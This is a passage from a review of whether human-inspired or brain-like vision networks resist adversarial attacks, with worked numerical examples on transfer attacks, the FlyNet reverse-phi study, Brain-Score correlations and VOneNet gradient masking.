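Ogasawara, Kubo and Sato (2023), in *Deep Robust Neural Networks Inspired by Human Cognitive Bias Against Transfer-based Attacks*, tested a human-inspired network against attacks. They note that adversarial training can lower both accuracy on clean images and robustness to random noise. People avoid this trade-off, and Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this to top-down processing, in which a bias overwrites the signals arriving from the eyes. Their network imitates this process by overwriting its internal signals according to a model of human cognitive bias.

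They evaluated the network on two datasets and report that it resisted transfer attacks with only a limited loss of clean accuracy. They also describe it as robust to random noise. Their abstract mentions no white-box attack and no measurement of a visual illusion. "Cognitive bias" is a broad term, so a network with such a bias might not misjudge the line lengths in a Müller-Lyer figure.

Transfer attacks are a realistic threat when a company runs a model on its own servers and attackers can't inspect it. But a network that resists them may only have different weaknesses from the network used to compute the attack. The four-pixel classifier from the first worked attack shows how misleading resistance to transfer attacks can be. Its weights were $(1,-2,3,-1)$, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 changed its answer for the image $(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ from A to B.

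Suppose a second classifier has the weights $(2,-1,-2,1)$. It gives the same image a score of 0.2, so it also answers A. The image that fooled the first classifier was $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.2,\,0.3)$, and the second classifier's score for it is

$$0.8-0.5-0.4+0.3=0.2.$$

The score has not changed at all, so the second classifier looks completely robust. An attack computed from its own weights gives the image $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.4,\,0.1)$ instead, with a score of

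$$0.8-0.5-0.8+0.1=-0.4,$$

and the answer changes to B. The second classifier is actually the weaker of the two. Its own attack needs a budget of just over 0.033 to succeed, while the attack on the first classifier needs just over 0.057.

A transfer attack is more informative when the network used to compute it closely resembles the target, as the simplified copy of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence did. For Ogasawara and colleagues' network, the copy should include the overwriting step. A white-box attack would also need to account for this step. If overwriting replaces a signal with a fixed value, the gradient through that signal is zero, which could cause gradient masking.

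A control for human likeness would keep the overwriting mechanism but replace the human bias with an arbitrary one of the same strength. If both versions resisted attacks equally well, the benefit would come from disrupting the signals rather than from resembling people.

### Training on images as an infant would see them

The most detailed attack results come from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which changes only the training images. Newborns have blurred vision and see little colour or contrast, and all three abilities improve over many years. The study combined measurements of this development into a training schedule for networks. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* instead places a fixed model of the brain's first visual area at the front of a network.

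The schedule, which Lu and colleagues call the developmental visual diet, alters each training image according to the network's simulated age:

- Blur represents poor visual acuity. For a person with 20/600 vision, the formula blurs an image 224 pixels wide with a filter whose standard deviation is about 9 pixels. For normal adult vision this falls to about 0.3 pixels.
- A contrast filter splits the image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deletes the weakest ones. The threshold is highest at birth and falls as contrast sensitivity improves.
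- Colour begins as pure grey, and the schedule gradually mixes in the original colours.

In the version that Lu and colleagues attacked, one pass through the training images represents two months of life, so development to age 25 takes 150 passes. All tests used clear, full-colour images.

This training made the networks rely much more on shape. Wichmann and Geirhos review a test that uses images with conflicting shapes and textures. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training followed the shape in 34% of its shape-or-texture choices. With developmental training on the same 1.5 million photographs, it followed the shape in 83%, compared with about 96% for adults. Clean accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points.

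Lu and colleagues then attacked networks from each kind of training. They used FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), a relative of FGSM that usually limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation. The table gives the average accuracy of three networks of each kind at the strongest setting tested.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Developmental training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17% | 40% |
| FGM | 13% | 32% |
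| PGD | 11% | 39% |

These are large improvements for networks that never trained on attacked images. Gradient masking is less of a concern here than with many defences, because the schedule adds nothing to the finished network, which is still an ordinary ResNet-50 with usable gradients.

The attacks, however, may have been fairly mild. Standard classifiers usually score close to zero under PGD at the budgets that robustness benchmarks use, so a score of 11% suggests a smaller budget or a weaker attack. PGD also lowered the developmental network's accuracy by only one point more than FGSM, despite its extra steps. This could happen if a single step was nearly optimal because the budgets were small, or if PGD failed to find the best perturbations. Running AutoAttack at several budgets would help distinguish these explanations.

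Lu and colleagues also describe their networks as robust to black-box attacks, but these attacks consisted of random noise. Good accuracy on noisy images is useful, but it is not evidence that the networks would resist an attacker who can query them, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

The same distinction affects their comparison with adversarial training, which used budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks performed well against FGM and FGSM. The developmental networks did better on random noise, with about twice the accuracy when the noise replaced individual pixels, and their training took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues call developmental training a competitive alternative. That is reasonable for poor-quality images, but their results do not show that it can replace adversarial training as a defence against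 deliberate attacks.

As further controls, Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with only the blur, only the contrast filter or only the colour change. The contrast filter alone raised the share of choices that followed shape to 73%, while blur alone raised it to 41%. The contrast filter also contributed most to adversarial robustness. This fits Wichmann and Geirhos's argument that tiny perturbations barely change outlines.

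A simpler explanation is that the contrast filter deletes weak patterns from the training images, so the network has less opportunity to learn from them early on. If attacks exploit such patterns, any filter that removes them might improve robustness, whether or not it resembles infant vision. Increased reliance on shape would then be a second effect of the filter.

A control by Lu and colleagues comes close to separating these explanations. They trained a network on the same range of degraded images, but in random rather than age order. The network trained in the normal order relied more on shape, which suggests that the order matters as well as the images. They report this comparison for shape and texture choices, and attacking the shuffled network would show whether robustness also depends on following the human sequence.

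None of these experiments measured a geometric illusion. Lu and colleagues did use a test called IllusionBench, in which the elements of a scene are arranged to form a large hidden shape. The best developmental network identified 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. But a network that identifies the shape is answering correctly, and it can do so without misjudging any length or angle.

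The networks could still be used for a direct test, with a MindSet readout measuring the Müller-Lyer illusion in each one. The set includes ordinary networks, networks with a single type of degradation and networks with the full schedule, all with the same architecture. If illusion strength and robust accuracy rose together across the set, the contrast filter might still be causing both. If robust accuracy rose while the illusion stayed the same or shrank, this would show that a network can become harder to attack without becoming more susceptible to the illusion.

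## A fly vision model in which an illusion and an attack disrupt the same computation

The training experiments above measured either an illusion or an attack in a given network, but not both. Garcia-Duran and colleagues measured both in a computer model of the fruit fly's visual system and looked for the computation that each one disrupts. To their knowledge, no one had previously traced a perceptual illusion and an adversarial stimulus to one computation in the same system. The illusion concerns motion, so the study provides no direct evidence about illusions of length or angle.

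### FlyNet and the collision task

A connectome maps the connections between neurons. It records how many synapses link two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion pathways and trained it to estimate the missing quantities. Garcia-Duran and colleagues call this model FlyNet.

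FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections. Its 64 types of neuron repeat across 721 columns, each of which receives light from one small part of the scene. The voltage $h_i$ of neuron $i$ changes according to

$$\tau_i\,\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_j w_{ij}f(h_j)+h_i^{\text{rest}}+l_i .$$

Here $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $f$ replaces negative values with zero, and $l_i$ is the light input, which only the photoreceptors receive. Neurons of the same type share their properties, so training adjusted only 734 parameters. Of these, 604 scale the connections between pairs of types, and the other 130 set resting voltages and response speeds.

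Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate motion in scenes from the animated film *Sintel*. They used no recordings from flies, yet the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Its T4 cells responded to moving light edges and its T5 cells to moving dark edges, as they do in flies. Both types have four subtypes, one for each of four directions of motion.

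Garcia-Duran and colleagues adapted FlyNet to a new task, predicting collisions, without changing its weights. They rendered videos of a sphere or cube that flies towards the viewer and either hits or narrowly misses. They trained a decoder on about 600,000 moments from 6,000 videos to read the activity of the 5,768 T4 and T5 cells (eight subtypes in 721 columns) and output p(hit), the probability of a collision. A second decoder estimates the object's position and velocity. This setup loosely copies the fly, in which neurons that detect expanding shapes combine T4 and T5 signals and trigger an escape jump.

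### Reverse-phi and the motion correlation

In the reverse-phi illusion, a pattern moves in one direction while its light and dark parts swap from one frame to the next. People and flies both respond as if it were moving the opposite way. In *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017) tested tethered flies walking on a ball. The flies turned with an ordinary moving pattern, but against a reverse-phi pattern at low and medium speeds. When the researchers silenced the T4 and T5 cells, the flies stopped turning in response to either pattern, although they walked as fast as before.

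The Hassenstein-Reichardt correlation, from a 1956 model of insect vision, explains the reversal. It compares two neighbouring points, A and B, at two moments. If each value is the brightness at a point minus the average brightness of the image, the correlation is

$$A_{\text{earlier}}\times B_{\text{later}}-B_{\text{earlier}}\times A_{\text{later}} .$$

Suppose a light spot starts at A, so that A is +0.4 and B is −0.1. The spot then moves to B, so that A becomes −0.1 and B becomes +0.4. The correlation is

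$$(0.4)(0.4)-(-0.1)(-0.1)=+0.15,$$

and the positive sign indicates motion from A to B. Now let the spot make the same move while the contrast of the later frame inverts, so that A becomes +0.1 and B becomes −0.4:

$$(0.4)(-0.4)-(-0.1)(0.1)=-0.15 .$$

Each product contains exactly one value from the later frame, so inverting that frame reverses the sign of the result. The correlation now indicates motion from B to A.

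For an approaching object, Garcia-Duran and colleagues took A as the point nearer the centre of the expansion. They averaged the correlation over time and over all such pairs of neighbours, with a delay of 80 milliseconds between the earlier and later moments. The average is positive when the image expands and negative when it contracts.

They then inverted the object's contrast every 330 milliseconds as it approached. FlyNet's p(hit) dropped sharply at each inversion and recovered before the next, and the errors in estimated position and velocity rose and fell at the same times. The effect is probably brief because the formula compares a frame from before the inversion with one from after it only during the first 80 milliseconds. The object kept its familiar textures throughout, so an unfamiliar appearance can't explain the errors.

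### Tracing the attack to the correlation

Garcia-Duran and colleagues attacked the texture on the object's surface, a grid of 128 by 128 grey values, instead of the pixels of the video. The texture stays fixed to the object, and its image expands as the object approaches. Starting from a familiar texture $X_0$, they searched for a texture $X$ that minimised

$$L_{\text{miss}}(X)+0.02\,\|X-X_0\|_2 .$$

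The first term is the classification loss with "miss" as the target answer, and the second penalises distance from the original texture. The resulting textures sharply lowered p(hit) for objects on a collision course and disrupted the position and velocity estimates.

The researchers used counterfactual restoration to test the simplest explanation, that FlyNet's decoders had never encountered such textures. Starting from the adversarial texture, they looked for the nearest texture that restored the correct answer. Across 30 trajectories, the restored textures were as far from the training textures as the adversarial ones were, but p(hit) and the estimates of position and velocity recovered.

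The recovery of p(hit) is weak evidence on its own, because the search optimised p(hit) directly. The restored texture could have been a second adversarial pattern that pushed the decoder towards "hit". The search did not target position or velocity, so their recovery is better evidence that the underlying motion signals had returned to normal. But the researchers measured distance by comparing grey values, and two textures can be equally distant by this measure without being equally unusual as inputs to the network.

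Next, they compared the activity of all 5,768 motion cells under each texture with their activity under reverse-phi, in the 330 milliseconds after the first contrast inversion.

| Texture | Correlation with reverse-phi activity | Distance from reverse-phi activity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.834 | 0.140 |
| Restored | 0.864 | 0.125 |
| Adversarial | 0.874 | 0.121 |

The adversarial texture produced activity most similar to the activity under reverse-phi. The differences between textures were statistically reliable but small. The restored texture, which FlyNet classified correctly, showed three-quarters of the increase in correlation with reverse-phi activity from the original texture to the adversarial one. Most of the added resemblance to reverse-phi therefore doesn't cause a wrong answer.

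The best evidence for a shared cause comes from the correlation. When FlyNet was most badly fooled, the correlation was close to its value under reverse-phi, and during restoration it tracked the errors in position and velocity. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimised textures using only the correlation, with no access to FlyNet or its decoders. Minimising it lowered p(hit) to about 0.3. Maximising it left p(hit) above 0.8, which shows that changing the texture does not by itself cause the failure. In another test, they minimised the correlation for 300 steps and then maximised it for 300 steps, and p(hit) fell and then recovered.

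This is a transfer attack in which a single formula replaces one of the two networks. Transfer between two large networks usually reveals little about the weakness they share, because each contains many computations an attack could exploit, whereas the formula contains only one.

It may seem odd that a texture that never flickers can have the same effect as inverting contrast. An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a striped texture gives neighbouring points, from the centre outwards, the values +1, +1, −1, −1, and then repeats. During the delay, the stripes move outwards by three points. Because the pattern repeats every four points, the result is identical to a move of one point inwards: +1, −1, −1, +1. The correlation for the first two points is

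$$(1)(-1)-(1)(1)=-2,$$

and every other neighbouring pair also gives −2. If the stripes had moved outwards by one point, every pair would have given +2. The same effect makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films.

Dhawan (2026) points out in *FlyHack*, an independent study of the same fly model, that inverting the contrast of equally wide light and dark stripes produces exactly the same image as shifting them by half a cycle. The attack's textures may work differently, since they don't have to be regular stripes.

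The experiments show that reversing the correlation is enough to cause the failure, but they don't show that every successful attack has to reverse it. Researchers could test this by attacking FlyNet while forcing the correlation to stay positive. If p(hit) still collapsed, the network would have a weakness unrelated to reverse-phi.

The attacks are also much larger than the usual perturbations in image classification. The smallest ones that made FlyNet misclassify at least 80% of frames had an average $\ell_2$ size of 16.1. Spread evenly over the texture's 16,384 values, this would change each value by about 0.13, or 32 of 255 brightness steps. Viewers would notice the change in the surface but would presumably still see the object approaching. Garcia-Duran and colleagues did not show the textures to people or flies.

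### Robustness with and without the fly's wiring

If fly-like wiring made a network robust, FlyNet should be more robust than similar networks without it. Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared it with a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which connects the same types of neuron but learns the pattern, strength and sign of the connections instead of taking them from the connectome. The CTRNN has 7.51 million connections, so to make the comparison fairer, they also pruned it to FlyNet's 1.51 million and trained it further.

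Other comparison models included an ordinary convolutional network and RAFT, an established motion-estimation network that refines its estimate over several rounds. Each robustness score in the table is the average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes. The ranges differ between columns, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Network | Trained parameters | PGD, $\ell_2$ budget | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget | Random noise on texture |
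|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 734 | 0.379 | 0.569 | 0.989 |
| CTRNN | 11,593 | 0.537 | 0.658 | 0.991 |
| Pruned CTRNN | 1.51 million | 0.616 | 0.675 | 0.985 |
| Convolutional, 2 frames | 414,064 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.931 |
| Convolutional, 10 frames | 414,858 | 0.448 | 0.605 | 0.993 |
| RAFT, 12 rounds | 5.3 million | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.986 |

FlyNet was less robust than both CTRNNs under every adversarial attack, but it did much better against ordinary video corruptions than against attacks. All three models scored at least 0.87 for each of six corruptions: noise on the texture, noise on the frames, shot noise (which imitates dim light), flicker, camera jitter and fog. The unpruned CTRNN was slightly more robust overall, but FlyNet scored higher than the pruned one under flicker.

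The three networks respond gradually to their input, so rapid disturbances partly average out. Giving the convolutional network 5 or 10 frames instead of 2 also improved its robustness to all six corruptions, which supports this explanation. An adversarial texture stays on the object from frame to frame, so averaging over time can't remove it in the same way.

FlyNet's clearest advantage is that it needs little computation. Processing a 100-frame video takes 0.186 billion arithmetic operations, while RAFT with 12 rounds needs about 147,000 times as many. But the pruned CTRNN needed just as few and was more robust to most attacks, so the efficiency seems to come from having few connections rather than from the fly's particular connections.

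The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wiring because the pruned CTRNN has about 2,000 times as many trained parameters as FlyNet and was trained differently. The study also used only one trained version of each network, so its error bars don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used a control that would suit this question better. It randomly rewires the fly network but preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections and keeps the 734 trained parameters. In an initial comparison with a cruder random network, the fly's wiring seemed to speed up learning. The error after five training steps was 0.514 with the fly's wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. But both networks had started from weights already adapted to the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started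 them from scratch and used the better control, the errors were 0.516 and 0.517. The study used a simple motion detection task and included no attacks, but researchers could run Garcia-Duran and colleagues' attack on the same rewired networks.

### Fifty versions of one model

Garcia-Duran and colleagues relied on a single trained version of the model, which is a particular problem because they had to assemble it from two. In the best-performing version, one of the eight motion subtypes preferred dark edges instead of light ones. They replaced that subtype's properties and incoming connection strengths with those from the second-best version, and all eight then had the expected preferences.

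Lappalainen and colleagues released 50 versions of the model with the same wiring but different trained values. Dhawan tested all of them on reverse-phi with moving stripes, and the results depended heavily on speed and stripe width. With a pattern that repeated every 30°, 46 of the 50 versions reversed at about 99° per second, but only 25 did at 66° per second. With a 90° pattern, 37 reversed at 66° per second and 3 at 197° per second.

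The results for the wide pattern resemble those of real flies. In Leonhardt and colleagues' experiment, turning against the 90° pattern peaked at about 64° per second, and at the highest speeds the flies turned weakly with the pattern. But a model doesn't need the fly's wiring to show this resemblance. Dhawan also trained small, medium and large convolutional networks to estimate motion, five of each size. All the small and medium networks reversed for the 90° pattern at 66° per second, and none of the 15 did at 197° per second.

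The model does not reproduce every illusion that flies have. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness gradients, as if it were moving. For each of the pattern's two orientations, only 3 of the 50 versions of the model responded as flies do, and no version did so for both.

Dhawan's own attack changed the brightness of each column directly to reverse the motion direction that the network reported. For stripes with a contrast of 0.5, the attack typically needed a budget of 0.27 times the contrast for ten versions of the fly model, 0.14 times for the small convolutional networks, and 0.19 times for the medium and large ones. The small networks have about as many parameters as the fly model and its decoder together. Random noise at the successful budgets never reversed the reported direction in 660 trials.

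The medium convolutional networks therefore withstood perturbations about 1.4 times as large as the small ones did. All ten networks had reversed for the same reverse-phi pattern, so sharing this illusion did not determine how robust they were.

Dhawan's attack supports the idea that adversarial perturbations can work by adding motion in the wrong direction. A plain striped pattern moving the opposite way also reversed the fly model's answer, but needed about twice the amplitude of the optimised perturbation. Dhawan suggests that the optimised perturbation concentrates the opposing motion where the network is most sensitive to it.

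Choosing the version with the lowest error does not solve the problem of variation. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii retrained groups of these models under nominally identical conditions in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026). According to Dhawan, they found that similar task performance did not reliably identify the versions whose cells respond like a fly's.

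Of the 50 versions, 25 reversed for the 30° pattern at 66° per second and 25 did not, so researchers could compare the robustness of the two groups while holding the architecture and wiring constant. This might need little new computation, because Dhawan already attacked all 50 while studying transfer. A difference in robustness could still have another cause in the trained values, but this comparison would address the question more directly than one between unrelated networks.

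### Would removing the illusion stop the attack?

Garcia-Duran and colleagues did not test a version of FlyNet with the illusion removed. Silencing the T4 and T5 cells would not provide this test, because the decoder would lose its entire input. Leonhardt and colleagues' simulations suggest a more selective change. They compared the simple correlation with a detector that processes light and dark signals in separate channels, as the fly's T4 and T5 pathways largely do. When the channels were completely separate, the detector still responded correctly to ordinary motion, but its response no longer reversed under reverse-phi.

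Real flies do reverse, and the simulations matched them once each channel also received 10% of the unfiltered brightness. The modified detector also reproduced the change in turning direction for wide patterns at high speed, which the simple correlation could not. The formula Garcia-Duran and colleagues used therefore simplifies the fly's circuit, but it is good enough to produce attacks on FlyNet.

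In the earlier examples of complete separation, one channel keeps the positive values and the other keeps the sizes of the negative values. Each channel replaces the remaining values with zero and computes its own correlation, and the detector adds the two correlations.

| Stimulus from the earlier examples | Simple correlation | Separate light and dark channels |
|---|---|---|
| Light spot moves from A to B, contrast inverts | −0.15 | 0 |
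| Stripes move outwards by one point | +2 | +1 |
| Stripes move outwards by three points | −2 | −1 |

The reversed signal from reverse-phi disappears, so the detector no longer shows the illusion in this example. But stripes that move outwards by three points still produce a correlation with the wrong sign, and this correlation is as strong as before relative to the response to ordinary motion. An attacker could still use the striped texture to make an approaching object appear to recede.

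An illusion and an attack can therefore disrupt the same computation even when a change that removes the illusion leaves the attack intact. Whether this would happen in FlyNet depends on how its adversarial textures reverse the correlation. Separating the light and dark channels should weaken the textures if they rely on combining the two signals, but should make little difference if they work like the stripes. Researchers could test this by training a version with strictly separate channels, confirming that it still detects collisions and no longer reverses under reverse-phi, and then computing a new attack against it.

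## Comparisons of human likeness and robustness across existing models

Garcia-Duran and colleagues followed one attack through one small network. Researchers can also take many trained networks, score each for human likeness and robust accuracy, and check whether the two scores rise together. This needs no new training, and a pattern that holds across a hundred networks is unlikely to result from the peculiarities of a single network. But trained networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a pattern.

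### Brain-Score and 118 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used Brain-Score, a public library of vision models and tests. It has 106 benchmarks in three groups:

- neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from areas of the primate visual cortex, such as V1, V2, V4 and IT;
- behavioural benchmarks check whether a network's answers resemble those of people in tests of object recognition;
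- engineering benchmarks measure performance on difficult images, such as photographs with reduced contrast.

Representational similarity analysis is one way to score a network against brain recordings. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to the network. For every pair of images, they calculate how much the two responses differ in the animal's brain and how much they differ in the network. A network scores well if the pairs that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the network.

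This kind of score depends only on the test images. Two networks could respond identically to all of them but differently to slightly altered versions, as the invented length networks did.

Brain-Score listed 434 models, and 197 of them were available. Hoak and colleagues dropped 72 that would not load or did not fit ImageNet, and another seven on which AutoAttack would not run. They attacked the remaining 118 at perturbation budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The largest of these is an eighth of the common 8/255. At the usual budgets, many of the models would have scored close to zero, leaving little variation to explain.

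They then averaged each network's scores within each group of benchmarks and compared the averages with robust accuracy.

| Average score | Budgets with a significant correlation | Most variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | all three | 13% |
| Behavioural | 0.25/255 only | 7.1% |
| Engineering | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 | 27% |

Explaining 13% of the variance in robust accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across networks, predicting it from each network's neural score would give a typical error of 18.7 points, only slightly better than the 20 points expected without the score. Hoak and colleagues call the average scores a weak indicator at best.

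The strongest predictor was the engineering average, which mostly measures performance on difficult images rather than similarity to people or monkeys. This suggests that general competence explains part of the pattern. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a network that recognizes few ordinary photographs must also score badly under attack, and it will probably do badly on many other benchmarks. Hoak and colleagues report simple correlations without adjusting for clean accuracy.

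Surprisingly, many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so the networks that behaved more like people were often easier to attack. Adversarial training may explain this. It raises robust accuracy but often lowers clean accuracy, which could lower a network's score on tests of object recognition. If so, the negative correlations would be a side effect of one training method and wouldn't show that human-like behaviour makes a network vulnerable.

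Hoak and colleagues do not discuss geometric illusions. The five benchmarks they describe individually concern brain responses to textures and the choice between shape and texture, and none measures such an illusion. A researcher could add the MindSet readout for the Müller-Lyer illusion to the same 118 networks and reuse the robustness scores.

### Shape, texture and a conflict in the wording

Hoak and colleagues expected the averages to hide differences between benchmarks, so they also correlated scores on each of the 106 benchmarks with robust accuracy at each budget. They report that the six strongest positive correlations all came from benchmarks of "selectivity towards texture", and they describe the best predictors in their conclusion as tests of a preference for texture over shape. Taken literally, this would mean that networks with a stronger preference for texture are harder to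 attack.

The scores support the opposite conclusion. Three of the benchmarks use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with elephant skin. Hoak and colleagues themselves describe these benchmarks as measuring how often a network identifies the object by its shape. Two of them, shape match and shape bias, come from Hermann and colleagues (2020) and differ in how they treat answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a network names the shape in 30 of 100 pictures, the texture in 20 and something else in 50, its shape match is 30%, but its shape bias is 60% because that measure leaves out the 50 other answers. A higher score on either means more reliance on shape, so a positive correlation with robustness means that networks that rely more on shape tend to be more robust.

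The other two benchmarks use pictures of natural textures to compare networks with neurons in V1 and V2. They do not measure a preference for texture, because a network can predict how those neurons respond to a picture of bark without relying on texture to identify a tree.

Read this way, the result agrees with the experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which training on images as an infant would see them increased both reliance on shape and robust accuracy. It also shares that experiment's weakness, since one cause could produce both changes. Hoak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Subramanian and colleagues that suggests a possible shared cause. People recognize objects using a limited range of coarse and fine detail, called a spatial-frequency channel. Subramanian and colleagues found that differences between the human channel and those of networks help explain both the networks' preference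 for shape or texture and their adversarial robustness.

Correlating 106 benchmarks with robust accuracy at three budgets gives 318 results, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no benchmark were related to robustness. The strongest results share a theme, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But scores on benchmarks that use the same kind of picture can vary together, so three such correlations are not independent confirmations.

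None of this shows whether shape-based networks have geometric illusions, since a network could rely on outlines to name objects and still measure the length of the shaft in a Müller-Lyer figure correctly.

### VOneNet and the attack that would not run

The seven networks that Hoak and colleagues excluded at the last step were the most relevant to their question. They were versions of VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* (2020). VOneNet puts a simulation of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. The simulation filters the image for edges of particular orientations and sizes, then adds random noise to the results to imitate the variability of real neurons. Training adjusts only the layers after the simulation.

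Dapello and colleagues reported that this front end made ResNet models more robust to white-box attacks and common image corruptions without reducing accuracy on clean images. If the result holds under stronger attacks, it would be good evidence that copying part of the visual system can protect a network that was never trained on attacked images.

Hoak and colleagues tried to include VOneNets, but AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this to "gradient alteration or masking" and suggest that the earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness.

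Random noise in a network could lead to an overestimate of its robustness. Suppose the true gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel is 0.1, but noise makes the measured gradient vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who uses the sign of the gradient from a single run will choose the right direction only 54% of the time. If many pixels have equal effects, the right and wrong moves mostly cancel, and the attack achieves about 8% of the shift in loss that the true gradient would give.

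| Runs averaged | Pixels moved the right way | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The network in this example is equally vulnerable in all three rows. An attacker who averages the gradient over 400 runs finds nearly all of the weakness that a single run misses. A multi-step attack such as PGD does some of this averaging already, because the noise is redrawn at each step. Its result would therefore fall in between.

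AutoAttack failed to run on VOneNet and so produced no robust accuracy, which leaves open whether the original evaluation missed much of the network's weakness. A program can fail on an unusual network for technical reasons, and "alteration or masking" covers several possible causes. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, needs no gradients, but Hoak and colleagues report no separate result for it. The original claim therefore remains uncertain, and AutoAttack's failure is a reason to repeat the evaluation with attacks suited to a noisy network.

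Such an evaluation could average the gradients and outputs over many runs. It could also compute attacks on a copy of VOneNet with the noise switched off and transfer them to the noisy version. Testing the noiseless copy directly would show how much of the protection comes from the edge filters and how much from the randomness. Only the filters are obviously related to how people judge lines and angles, but they wouldn't guarantee a human-like illusion.

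Excluding the VOneNets, which were 7 of the 125 networks that reached that step, also affects the correlations. If they are both brain-like and robust, leaving them out made the link between the two look weaker than it is. If their robustness disappears under a better attack, including them would have weakened the link further.

Guo and colleagues found that individual sites in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex were about as sensitive to perturbations as units in adversarially trained networks, so there may also be a limit to how much robustness a model can gain by matching the brain more closely.

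### Illusory contours from a robust network

So far the question has been whether human-like networks are robust. The reverse question is whether a network acquires human illusions when researchers make it robust.

Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, took a ResNet-50 that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs robustly. It had no training on illusions and no added feedback connections, unlike the predictive-coding network of Pang and colleagues. Toosi and Miller instead reused the calculation that sends errors backwards through a network during training, but let the errors change the network's activity while the weights stayed fixed:

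1. Show the network an illusion figure and compute its activity in the usual way.
2. Compute an error at a higher layer, either the difference from the layer's original response or the difference from a chosen target.
3. Send the error backwards to an early layer, using the same calculation as in training.
4. Rescale the error and add it to the activity there.
5. Repeat until the activity settles.

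If $x_t$ is the early activity after $t$ rounds, $\tilde e_t$ is the rescaled error that comes back and $\alpha$ is the step size, the update is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\tilde e_t .$$

When the input was a Kanizsa square, edge-like patterns appeared around the area where people see a white square. Toosi and Miller also used Rubin's vase, which people can see as either a vase or two faces. The object-trained network produced vase-like patterns, and a network with the same architecture trained to recognize faces produced face-like ones.

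This procedure is closely related to an adversarial attack. Both keep the weights fixed and use the network's gradients to change an image or the activity it produces. An attack increases the loss, while this procedure is meant to reduce an error.

In an invented example of how the procedure could complete an edge, three units measure edge strength at neighbouring positions, and a higher unit adds up their activity. A complete edge gives (1, 1, 1), which totals 3, while a figure with a gap gives (1, 0, 1), which totals 2. If the target is 3, the figure with a gap produces an error of 1, which the backward pass sends equally to all three positions. With a step size of 0.1, the activity becomes (1.1, 0.1, 1.1), then (1.17, 0.17, 1.17), and settles at about (1.33, 0.33, 1.33), so the middle unit's activity now indicates a faint edge where the figure has none.

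A second network is the same except that its higher unit has 100 more inputs from the background, half weighted +1 and half −1. These inputs cancel on a uniform background, so the total for the figure with a gap is still 2. But the backward pass now divides the correction among 103 inputs. With small enough steps, the middle unit ends up at only about 0.01, and speckles of the same size cover the background. An attacker could also use those 100 weights to change the total, so the second network is much less robust than the first.

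Both invented networks have weights that favor continuing an edge across the gap. Robustness only removes the background weights that would otherwise hide the result. If real networks work the same way, an ordinary ResNet-50 might produce mostly noise under Toosi and Miller's procedure even if it had learned just as much about contours as a robust one.

Toosi and Miller do not report the obvious control, which is to run the procedure on an ordinary network with the same ResNet-50 architecture. Their results therefore show that a robust network can produce illusory contours, but not that robustness is necessary. They also do not report a result for outward-facing discs, the control that Pang and colleagues used, or a numerical measure of the contours' strength.

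Toosi and Miller (2024) explain why robust training might matter in their workshop paper, *Illusions as features*. They argue that the errors flowing backwards through a robust classifier approximate the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$, the log probability of image $x$ given category $y$. Following that gradient would make an image more typical of its category, which is what a generative model does. They conclude that illusions are by-products of efficient vision rather than mistakes. A later preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, describes the link between classification errors and the image distribution as an approximation that holds "under stated assumptions".

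*Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* describes a related procedure and a control experiment that varied the training images. Networks trained on pictures of objects produced Kanizsa illusions, while networks trained only on faces or scenes did not, which supports the idea that the illusory contours depend on what a network has learned. The experiment doesn't show the effect of robustness, which would require comparing networks trained on the same images with different methods.

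The project page for Toosi and Miller's *Generative Inference* shows effects including illusory contours, illusory brightness, spreading colour and figure-ground separation, but no illusions of length, size or angle. The procedure could be extended to the Müller-Lyer figure by running it on a line with splayed or folded-back fins and measuring the length of the inferred line with a readout. If the line became longer with splayed fins and shorter with folded-back ones, and only in the robust network, this would directly link adversarial training to a geometric illusion.

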